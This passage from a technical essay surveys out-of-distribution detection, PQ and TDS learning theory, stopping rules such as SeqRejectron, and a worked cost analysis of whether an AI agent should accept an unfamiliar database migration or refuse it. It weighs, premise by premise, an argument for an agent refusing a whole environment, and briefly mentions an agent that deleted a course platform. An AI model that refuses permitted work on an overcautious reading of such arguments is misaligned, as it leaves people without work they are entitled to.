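The evidence so far comes mostly from classifiers, but CoinRun tests whether a system that acts notices that its environment has changed. CoinRun is a video game in which a character jumps over walls, gaps and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put it in random places. The agents jumped skilfully past the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They had learned to go right, because in training that always led to the coin.

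In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its results. But with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked too late, after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which a capable mentor finishes the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline was to ask at random at the start of a level. If the agent asks in 30% of levels, the average score lies 30% of the way from the agent's unaided score to the mentor's. A useful detector should do better than this with the same amount of help. Neither disagreement among several models nor SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around the training data, did.

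The two methods that did best were simple. One asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked at random on every time step, so longer attempts were more likely to end in a request. With a 1% chance per step, the agent asks in about 39% of attempts that last 50 steps and 87% of those that last 200. Asking at random works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm and leaves time to ask. It would be useless if the wrong goal were dangerous. Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

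The researchers had changed the whole environment, and anyone who recorded the coin's position would have seen this in the first level or two. Pooling the agent's own features over 400 levels might not have helped. Pooling multiplies a shift by the square root of the number of observations, but there may be no shift if the features don't reflect the coin's position. So someone who knows what matters in the job has to choose what to measure. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a wider benchmark, YRC-Bench, for agents that must decide when to hand over control without having practised with an expert in training.

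### Can OOD detection work at all?

A detector normally learns from familiar data alone, but unfamiliar data could be almost anything, including data that closely resembles what the detector learned from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in some settings no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. They also found that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

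*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) attributes part of this pessimism to a strict definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough whatever the data are like. Non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size depend on the data, and under this definition several of the negative results become positive. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, which might be able to learn a good detector but have no way to know in advance how many images it needs.

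Li and colleagues argue that common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Highest-probability scores measure doubt about which known label fits, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what a dog looks like, and may confidently call one a truck. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on the models' outputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its Mahalanobis distances separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

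The obvious fixes didn't solve the problem. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of outside images cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in that category classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Disagreement among models becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grow, because the models become more confident on all inputs. Larger models helped, but the improvement with size was slow.

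This objection is strong against a detector that must judge one input without knowing what the unfamiliar data will look like, but weaker against a pooled test. Li and colleagues found that distance scores improved by more than 10 percentage points when they used only the features that best separated the two kinds of image, but that nobody can pick those features without seeing the unfamiliar data. A sample from the new environment provides that data. Even the poor score on dogs could be enough to judge a whole environment. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.537 corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, and roughly 930 photographs of dogs would give a z-score of 4.

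Li and colleagues also ask whether detection is the right aim. A hospital would usually prefer a model that reads its X-rays correctly to one that flags them as different.

### Agents with unknown training data

Most developers of large language models don't publish their training data, so the billing company can't check whether its database resembles anything the agent has seen. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoided this problem by training 81 models themselves, on 4.68 million prompts. They compared 192 real shifts in user prompts across time, user groups and regions. Performance fell most between groups and regions, and over time the loss was correlated with the measured shift. So for language models, unfamiliarity gives some indication of failure, at least when someone can measure it.

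A company can also monitor the model's answers. Saeed and colleagues counted how often a model chose each option in windows of 50 decisions and compared this with the usual frequencies. This method detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of correct options, which detectors based on confidence or internal features had missed. The billing company could do this with a trial run on a copy of the database. If the agent usually marks 5 accounts in 50 as closed and now marks 20, someone should find out why before the agent works on the live records.

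In their system, a reject option can also become refusal of the whole environment. The system answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold that has passed a statistical test on labelled data. If no threshold passes, it abstains on everything. The test's guarantee on the error rate covers only environments like those in the labelled data. With a target error rate of 10%, the system exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data, depending on the model. A threshold on the highest predicted probability exceeded it in 5 to 15.

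The reference examples that Zhou and colleagues use can also come from a period when the system was known to work, instead of from the training data. Such examples are arguably a better standard for deciding whether to accept a job. If the billing company has records of 30 similar migrations that the agent completed correctly, it can compare the new job with those, regardless of what the model saw in training, but a company planning its first migration has no such records.

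## Rejecting a whole test set or single points: what learning theory proves

A hospital with a batch of unlabelled X-rays from new patients can use them to pick out the images its model shouldn't classify, or to decide whether to use the model on these patients at all. Learning theory formalizes the first choice as PQ learning, where the learner may refuse individual test points, and the second as testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), where it may reject the whole test set. In both, the learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way.

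Both models assume that the right answer to an input x, written f(x), is the same in training and in use, so they can't protect the billing agent from a code whose meaning has changed. In their basic form, they also assume that f belongs to a known class of candidate rules, such as all the straight lines that could separate sick patients from healthy ones on a chart.

### The two guarantees

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning. The learner produces a classifier h and a selector g, where g(x) = 1 means "answer" and g(x) = 0 means "refuse". Someone chooses an error level ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must meet two conditions:

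- **Accuracy:** Pr_Q[g(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε. Of all test points, at most a share ε get a wrong answer.
- **Rejection rate:** Pr_P[g(x) = 0] ≤ ε. Of points like those in training, the learner refuses at most a share ε.

The fixed limit on refusals applies to P rather than Q because the learner might have to refuse every test point if they all came from an unseen region. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the refusal rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and under Q.

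Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined TDS learning. Here the learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and produces a classifier h. Again with probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Suppose the hospital trained its model only on images of adults, and the new batch has 1,000 images, 700 from adults like those in training and 300 from children. The total variation distance is 0.3. Let ε be 0.05.

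A PQ learner may refuse about 35 of the adults' images and all 300 of the children's. That leaves at least 665 answers, of which at most 50 are wrong. The error rate among the answers could reach 7.5% because the error limit is a share of all test points. The learner may also answer some of the children's images if the training data determine the correct answers.

A TDS learner must accept or reject the whole batch. It may accept only if its classifier is wrong on at most 50 of the 1,000 images, so even if it gets every adult right, it must also be right about at least 250 of the 300 children. Otherwise it must reject everything, including the 700 adult images it could have read. The definition also lets it reject a batch on which it would have done well, because completeness requires it to accept only when Q and P are identical, and even one child among a million adults makes them differ.

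### How Rejectron decides what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Rejectron, that achieves the PQ guarantee:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled training data.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many test points as possible.
3. Refuse every point on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat with the points that remain, and stop when no such c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test points.

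Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test points, so at ε = 0.05 there can be at most 20 rounds. The Detectron test described earlier searches for disagreement in much the same way, but uses it to raise a single alarm about the whole sample.

The accuracy guarantee holds because the true rule f is in the class and makes no errors on the training data, so it is always a candidate for c. If h answered more than a share ε of the test points incorrectly, f would disagree with it on those points and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never refuses a training point, and a selector that accepts every point in a large training sample will rarely refuse a new point from P.

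The algorithm must see the unlabelled test points before it answers. For example, a spammer who finds one explicit image that a filter misses can send it thousands of times, and the copies look suspicious only as a group. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of Rejectron that needs no labels refused mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

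The guarantee takes a lot of data. When P and Q are the same, an ordinary learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. PQ learning achieves only √(d/n), so halving the error takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better for some classes. Under their formula, a linear rule based on nine measurements (d = 10) would need about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee, with 95% confidence, at most 10% errors and 5% refusals. Each of those sets is nearly three times the number of X-rays in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. However, the formula covers the worst possible pair of distributions, and most real pairs would probably need far fewer examples.

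Label noise makes this worse. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of cases, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η. For example, if the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases, the learner may get wrong or refuse roughly 10%.

Refusals can also be unfair. In the X-ray example, nearly all of them affect children. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases. They prefer that developers collect more varied training data or, in some cases, not use machine learning.

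### Turning refused points into a rejected set

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan run the PQ learner with a stricter error level, ε/4, and set aside some unlabelled test points that the PQ learner hasn't seen. If the selector refuses more than a fraction ε/3 of these points, they reject the whole test set. Otherwise they accept it and use h everywhere, ignoring the selector.

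This is sound because every error h makes is on a point the selector would either refuse or answer. With a large enough held-out sample, acceptance means the selector refuses at most 2ε/3 of the test distribution. Errors on the points it answers add at most ε/4, so the total is below ε. The method is also complete, because if Q = P the selector refuses at most ε/4 of the points, which is under the threshold.

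At ε = 0.05 the threshold is about 1.7%. A PQ learner that refuses the children's images refuses 30% of the batch, so this method rejects the whole batch and discards the answers the PQ learner had already produced for the adults. A hospital that had a PQ learner would have little reason to reject the whole batch unless it needed an answer for every patient or couldn't handle 300 refused cases.

### Turning a rejected set into refused points

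The reverse is also possible, although it looks much harder because a TDS learner that rejects a batch doesn't identify which images caused the rejection. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that anyone with a TDS learner that works for every training distribution can use it to build a PQ learner.

The PQ learner first runs the TDS learner on the training and test data. If the TDS learner reliably accepts, its classifier is already accurate on Q, so the PQ learner can answer every point. The PQ learner has more to do when the TDS learner rejects.

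A rejection shows that the TDS learner can tell the training distribution P from the test distribution Q, at least slightly, when it sees m points at once. It rejects sets drawn from P at most 1% of the time, and the proof concerns cases where it rejects sets drawn from Q at least 2% of the time. Suppose m is 1,000, and the unlabelled images in a set drawn from P are replaced one at a time with images from Q. With a suitable labelled training sample held fixed, the chance of acceptance falls by at least 0.003 over the 1,000 swaps, so at least one swap must lower it by at least 0.003/1,000, or three in a million.

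That swap provides a test for single images. The other 999 images stay fixed, a new image goes in the remaining slot, and the TDS learner is run on the set. Acceptance is weak evidence that the new image came from P, and rejection that it came from Q. Klivans and colleagues call this test a weak distinguisher, and its advantage over guessing is on the order of 1/m.

Boosting is the standard way to combine many weak tests into a strong one. Ordinary boosting reweights the data after each round so that the next test concentrates on the points the earlier ones got wrong. It can fail to progress here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data. The learner then provides no new test, only a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted data but perhaps not on Q.

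Klivans and colleagues avoid this by sorting the points through a branching program, a kind of flow chart. Every point starts at the top, and at each node a weak distinguisher sends it one way or the other, so that training-like points drift to one side and test-like points to the other. At each node the algorithm looks only at the points that get there:

- If training points hardly ever reach the node, the learner refuses everything there. This adds almost nothing to the refusal rate on P.
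- If test points hardly ever reach it, the learner can give any answer, since errors there add almost nothing to the error on Q.
- If both kinds reach it and the TDS learner accepts them, the learner answers using the classifier it supplies for that node.
- If both kinds reach it and the TDS learner rejects them, the rejection yields a new weak distinguisher, and the algorithm splits the points again.

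After enough levels, nearly all the remaining points are on the correct side, and the learner refuses those on the test-like side. This divides the whole input space into regions where the learner answers and regions where it refuses. The errors and the refusal rate are both at most a constant times ε. In the X-ray example, the learner would answer on the adults' images and refuse most of the children's, because they would fall in regions where training images are rare.

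The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the time and data that the TDS learner needs, so theorists call it efficient, but it isn't practical. The number of levels grows with m² log(1/ε), so with m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 there would be millions of levels, and the algorithm may run the TDS learner many times at each node.

Still, the theorem bears on a common argument for refusing a whole environment, that a system may be able to tell that something is wrong but not which cases are affected. In the theorem's setting, a method that can judge any batch can also find the affected cases if someone can rerun it on slices of the data. The difficulty of sorting the cases therefore doesn't force anyone to reject the whole set and give up answers. However, the proof relies on drawing fresh, independent samples, which an agent's 200 commands on one database are not.

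### What no efficient learner can do, as far as anyone knows

The equivalence also transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. A halfspace is a rule that accepts a case if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Computers can learn halfspaces quickly when training and test data come from the same distribution. Klivans and colleagues show that a TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would be at least as hard to build as a learner for intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. An intersection accepts a case only if it passes every threshold. No polynomial-time algorithm was known for learning intersections of even two halfspaces.

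The difficulty extends to simpler rules such as conjunctions. A conjunction is true when every condition on a list holds. An efficient TDS learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which are true when every condition on at least one of several lists holds. Learning DNF formulas efficiently is another famous open problem.

Both problems were open in May 2026, when the equivalence paper appeared. Complexity theory has moved quickly since then, so the strength of these hardness results depends on the current status of the two problems. A fast algorithm for DNF formulas would remove the evidence that TDS learning of conjunctions is hard, but it wouldn't by itself give a TDS learner, because the known reduction only turns a TDS learner into an algorithm for DNF formulas.

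Klivans and colleagues also get around this obstacle with membership queries, which let the learner ask for the correct label of any point, even an invented one, before it sees the test data. With these queries, it can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time, whatever the training and test distributions are. For the billing agent, this would be like asking staff how they would treat made-up records. It may learn more from their answers than from another thousand ordinary records.

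### When the training data have a known structure

Efficient learners also exist when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as the multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) or uniformly random strings of bits. The 2024 paper by Klivans and colleagues uses moment matching. The learner averages each feature over the test data, then averages products of two features, three features and so on, up to some limit. If any average is too far from its value in the training distribution, the learner rejects the test set. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses that to classify the test data. For halfspaces and Gaussian data with d features, a refined version takes time d^O(log 1/ε), only slightly worse than polynomial. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, polynomial time is enough.

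Moment matching can be far too strict. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can reject a test set whose total variation distance from the training data is much smaller than ε. A few children among thousands of adults could cause the whole batch to be rejected, even though misclassifying all of them would keep the error far below 5%. The paper's tolerant TDS learners accept whenever the distance is below a constant multiple of ε. They would accept a batch with a few stray images of children, but may still reject one with 30% children.

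For structured training data, the same paper gave the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. They repeatedly look for a region where almost all the points are outliers and refuse everything in it. For halfspaces with Gaussian training data and no label noise, the running time has the same form as for rejecting whole sets. More recently, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended efficient PQ learning to DNF formulas when the training data are uniformly random. The exponent in the running time now grows with the square of the logarithm of the formula's size, rather than with the square root of the size. So refusing single points takes little more computing time than rejecting whole sets in these cases too.

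Structure doesn't always help. Suppose patients are healthy when their measurements fall inside some convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that, even with Gaussian training data, a TDS learner for such rules needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test samples once the number of features d is large enough. For 1,000 features that would be about a trillion. A faster algorithm can't reduce the number of samples required. The bound also applies to PQ learning, since a PQ learner yields a TDS learner.

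### Stopping partway through a sequence

All of these results treat test points as separate cases. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to a system that takes a series of actions and may stop at any step. The learner has recordings of an expert in a training environment M, which show every situation and action, and recordings of the same expert in a test environment N, which show only the situations. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where skilled drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

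The learner produces a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a stopping time τ. Let H be the number of steps in a full run, and let π* be the expert's policy. The requirements are:

- **Completeness:** Pr_M,π[τ ≤ H] ≤ ε. In the training environment, the learner stops early in at most a share ε of runs.
- **Soundness:** J_N(π, τ) − J_N(π*, τ) ≤ ε, where J_N is the expected cost in the test environment of the steps before τ. Up to the point where it stops, the learner does almost as well as the expert would under the same stopping rule.

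A policy that always stops at once is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

The obvious approach is to apply Rejectron separately at each of the H steps in a run. A run then succeeds only if every step does, so the error allowed per step shrinks as 1/H. The data needed for PQ learning grow with the inverse square of the error, so the number of recorded runs needed grows as H². With 200 commands, the billing agent would need 40,000 times as many recorded runs as an agent that issues only one.

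Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, judges the run as a whole. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, it works as follows:

1. List every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions in the training environment.
2. Pick one of these, π₀, to control the system.
3. Use the recordings from the test environment to choose a small set of other policies from the list, called validators.
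4. Before each action, check what every validator would do. Continue while they all agree with π₀, and stop at the first disagreement.

Each validator is an alternative explanation of the expert's behaviour. Suppose one policy treats an unexplained billing code as a closed account, another treats it as a special price, and both fit everything the expert did in training. If one controls the agent and the other is a validator, the agent stops before acting on the first record with that code.

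The expert's own policy is on the list, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Using every policy on the list as a validator would be safe, but the agent would stop far too often, even in familiar environments. Goel and colleagues proved that a few validators are enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the challenger disagrees with π₀ before any of the validators do is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. A result from game theory turns this into a way of choosing validators that works against any challenger, including the expert. So in most runs the agent stops no later than the first point where it would have departed from the expert. The number of validators depends on the desired error and confidence, not on the length of the run.

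The number of recorded runs needed therefore grows with log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and no longer includes the factor of H². If this came to 1,000 runs for the billing job, the step-by-step method would need 40 million. Both figures come from the proofs' guarantees, and a step-by-step method might do better in practice.

The length of the job can still increase the bound in two ways. The bound grows with the square of C_max, the greatest total cost of a run. If the worst outcome is one ruined database, C_max can stay at 1 however many commands there are. But if each of the 200 commands can do a separate unit of damage, C_max is 200 and the factor of 40,000 returns. Using a different rule at each step also greatly increases the number of candidate policies, which adds a factor of H.

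When an expert doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation, SeqRejectron adds up the small differences between each validator's action probabilities and those of π₀, and stops when the total for any validator passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues tried this on a simulated lunar lander trained in still air and then tested in wind. They used 30 recordings from each environment and three validators, and repeated the test 20 times. With a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in still air but often did in the wind. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single simulator and the researchers picked the validators with a practical shortcut that the theorems don't cover.

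### An advance sample and free stopping

The guarantees for PQ and TDS learning need unlabelled data from the test environment before the learner decides what to refuse. A hospital that reads X-rays in batches has such data. Goldwasser and colleagues add that refusals can be useful even in hindsight, for example if they reveal a cluster of strange lung scans from a new disease. SeqRejectron needs more, namely recordings of an expert doing the same job in the new environment. This suits a driverless car, because people have already driven the streets of the new city. It hardly suits the billing company, which will move its records only once and wouldn't need the agent if an engineer had already been recorded doing the migration.

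The theorems also include no penalty for stopping. Chow's rule assigns a penalty c to every rejection, but a TDS learner incurs none for rejecting a slightly unusual test set. SeqRejectron's soundness condition counts only losses incurred before the agent stops, so an agent that stops at call 120 with half the records in each database may satisfy it. Goel and colleagues illustrate their model with a car that pulls over in a blizzard, which assumes the car has somewhere safe to pull over.

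Another version of the guarantee, called switched regret, counts the costs of the whole run, with the expert taking over when the agent stops. If the agent has left the databases in a state that even an expert can't easily repair, this measure includes the damage. But it assumes that the expert can take over immediately, and it doesn't count the expert's time. If the agent stops at two in the morning and no engineer is on call, neither version accounts for what happens to the invoices that arrive before morning.

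## The argument for staying out, premise by premise

Whether the billing agent should take the job depends on costs that the learning theorems leave out, such as the invoices that go astray while each database holds half the records. One argument for refusing takes these costs into account:

1. Small risks add up over many steps.
2. Checks inside an unfamiliar environment share blind spots.
3. Leaving midway can cost more than never starting.
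4. Refusing is cheap.

If all four premises are true, the agent should stay out, no matter how carefully it would have worked. But each premise is true of only some environments.

### The billing job in numbers

Suppose the finished migration is worth 100 to the company, and a disaster, such as the loss of the customer records, would leave it 10,000 worse off than a success. Each of the 200 commands has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all of them run safely is 0.9995^200, or about 90.5%, so the expected loss from disaster is about 952. That is more than the 100 the migration is worth, so if we assume for now that the company loses nothing when the agent refuses, an agent without checks should refuse.

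Checks remove some share c of this risk. With a risk of p per step and n steps, the chance of disaster is then:

P = 1 − (1 − (1 − c)p)^n

| Share of risk the checks remove | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Net value of taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 952 | −852 |
| 80% | 2.0% | 198 | −98 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |

Checks that catch 80% of dangerous commands aren't good enough for this job, because the break-even point is about 90%. These figures are invented, and a real company would have only rough estimates. If a disaster would bankrupt the company, its cost should include everything the company would lose, as well as the repair bill.

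### Do small risks add up?

The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe on it, assuming none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, even if the risk varies from step to step.

The best objection is that an agent may become safer as it gets further into a job. The nearest evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, which gives its success rate a half-life. In 2026 Ord dropped this view and concluded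 that the risk falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't settle the question. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and the risk per minute is constant within each task. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes are on easy ones, so the overall curve flattens and the risk per minute appears to fall.

Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk falls during a task, the two-hour task is easier than the two short runs, and if the risk rises, it is harder. In an older release of METR's data, results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising risk. In a newer release, the answer depended on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao warns that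 the apparent rise may only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. The data also cover failures of every kind, and most failures aren't disasters.

Who is right makes little difference for the billing job. Even if the risk vanished after the twentieth command, the expected loss without checks would still be about 100, which is all the job is worth.

How the risk is spread across databases matters more. The figure of 0.0005 could be an average over ten databases, one with a risk of 0.005 per command and nine with no risk. The expected loss would then be 633 instead of 952, because a disaster can happen only once in the dangerous database. The company would also have a strong reason to find out which kind of database it has.

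### Do the checks share blind spots?

Suppose one check catches 80% of the dangerous commands, and the company adds a second that is just as good. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, together they catch 96%, and the expected loss falls from 198 to 40. If they miss exactly the same commands, the expected loss doesn't change. To break even, the second check has to catch half of what the first one misses.

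Agents are often bad at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often language models failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. The failure rate averaged 64.5% across the models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

A different model may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports that accuracy doesn't guarantee independence, but it found that when models judged other models' answers, their judgments were about as correlated across providers as within one. Changing the type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated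 nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

However, the overlap is far from complete. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the reviewer's skill rather than its independence. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the original.

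If these shares applied to the billing job, the expected loss would be 557 with two reviews by the original model and 424 with the mixed pair, both far too high. But many of Song's errors were minor, and a check built for one danger could do much better.

The most independent check may not use a language model. A short script can compare the customers' total balance before and after the move, and it won't misread an unexplained code as the agent might. But the script can still rely on the same wrong information the agent has, just as Grigorev's approval did when his agent deleted the course platform.

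So nobody can be sure that checks that worked elsewhere will work in a new environment. Suppose they have a 90% chance of removing 95% of the risk, as expected, and a 10% chance of catching nothing. The expected loss is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 952, or about 140, so the job now has a net value of −40. Refusing is better if the chance that the checks catch nothing is above about 5.6%.

### Looking before entering

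The agent may be able to find such a blind spot before it changes anything. Suppose a read-only look at the database costs 5 and always reveals whether the checks will work. The agent enters in the 90% of cases where they will work, for a net value of 50 each time, and refuses in the rest. This plan is worth 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40. The company should pay up to 45 for the look.

If the checks instead removed 85.5% of the risk in every database, the expected loss would be nearly the same, at 144. Looking would then be useless because the agent would have nothing to discover. So looking helps only if the danger is concentrated in some environments that the agent can recognise.

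Real looks are less reliable. If this one misses the blind spot half the time, the plan has a net value of about −2, slightly worse than refusing without looking. The look has to catch the blind spot at least 53% of the time for the plan to do as well as refusing.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves a general result about this kind of plan. A controller is committed once it takes an action that would leave it no safe way to continue if the environment turned out to be the dangerous one. Information from that action comes too late, so the controller must collect its evidence beforehand, using only actions that are safe in every environment not yet ruled out.

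In one of Saligrama's examples, a device may be healthy or worn. Running it at higher power earns more, but a worn device can take only a limited amount of heat. Low power is safe in either case, but the readings are noisy and reveal little. However long the controller waits, it can safely collect only a fixed amount of evidence, and it needs more evidence for longer jobs. It therefore loses a fixed share of what it could have earned from a healthy device. A vehicle that needs to learn how its brakes respond does much better. Hard braking is safe, informative and repeatable, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

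Reading the billing records is like the braking test if the danger is in the records themselves, such as an unexplained code, and like the worn device if the danger is in how the old database reacts to changes. The company could test those reactions on a copy, provided the copy behaves like the original.

### Is leaving midway worse than never starting?

An agent that skips the look might still notice during the work that its checks aren't catching anything, and leave. This is a reasonable substitute for a look only if the agent finds the problem early. If it notices after 20 commands and the penalty for leaving is 50, taking the job has a net value of about 30. If it notices only after 120 commands, the net value is about −13 even with no penalty for leaving, because by then the agent has run a 5.8% risk of disaster in the databases where the checks fail.

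Once the agent knows that its checks have failed, it should leave if the exit cost is below:

D × (chance of disaster in the remaining steps) − V

Here D is the cost of a disaster and V is the value of the finished job. The limit is 761 after 20 commands and 292 after 120. After 180, with 20 commands left, it is about 0, so finishing is about as good as leaving, even if leaving is free. Meanwhile, the real exit cost has probably risen, so an agent that notices the danger late may have no good choice.

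In other environments, leaving does little harm. If the company kept using the old database until the new one was complete, stopping at call 120 would waste only the agent's work. The stopping rules of Goel and colleagues include no penalty for leaving, so they suit this arrangement much better than a live migration.

An agent can also try to avoid actions it can't recover from. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a Reversibility Shield for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. Before each action, the shield estimates the chance that the agent could still return to its starting conditions after it, and overrides the action if that chance is too low. However, the shield learns from examples in which the traps are labelled. In a new environment, the agent may not know which actions lead to one.

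### The Heaven or Hell problem

All these calculations assume that the agent has some idea of the odds. In an unfamiliar environment it may have none, and trying an action to learn more could itself cause the disaster.

Researchers call the simplest version the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state where it earns 0 forever. It can't leave either state, and it has no evidence about which action is which.

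Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, the reward it loses by not following the best policy. If the two actions are equally likely to be the good one, the agent's expected regret over T steps is about T/2, and *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that no algorithm can do better. After one step, the agent knows which action was the good one but can no longer use that knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a similar example to Hutter in 2005.

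Most learning algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some researchers instead compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent already in Hell has no regret, since nothing it does there makes a difference.

Refusing to choose would keep the agent out of Hell, but also out of Heaven. To do better, it needs help from someone who knows the environment, or reason to think the new actions resemble familiar ones. Two recent theorems use these ideas.

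### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor, who can show it what to do in the current situation. The agent works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

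The agent also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its proposals.

The central assumption is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor showed to be safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice there. For any other situation s′, the assumption is:

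|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Here L is a fixed number. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary learning algorithms can learn. Under these assumptions, the agent's regret compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. So the agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable.

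The assumption about the class of policies is necessary. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that without it, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent keeps meeting situations that the mentor's past answers don't cover and has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

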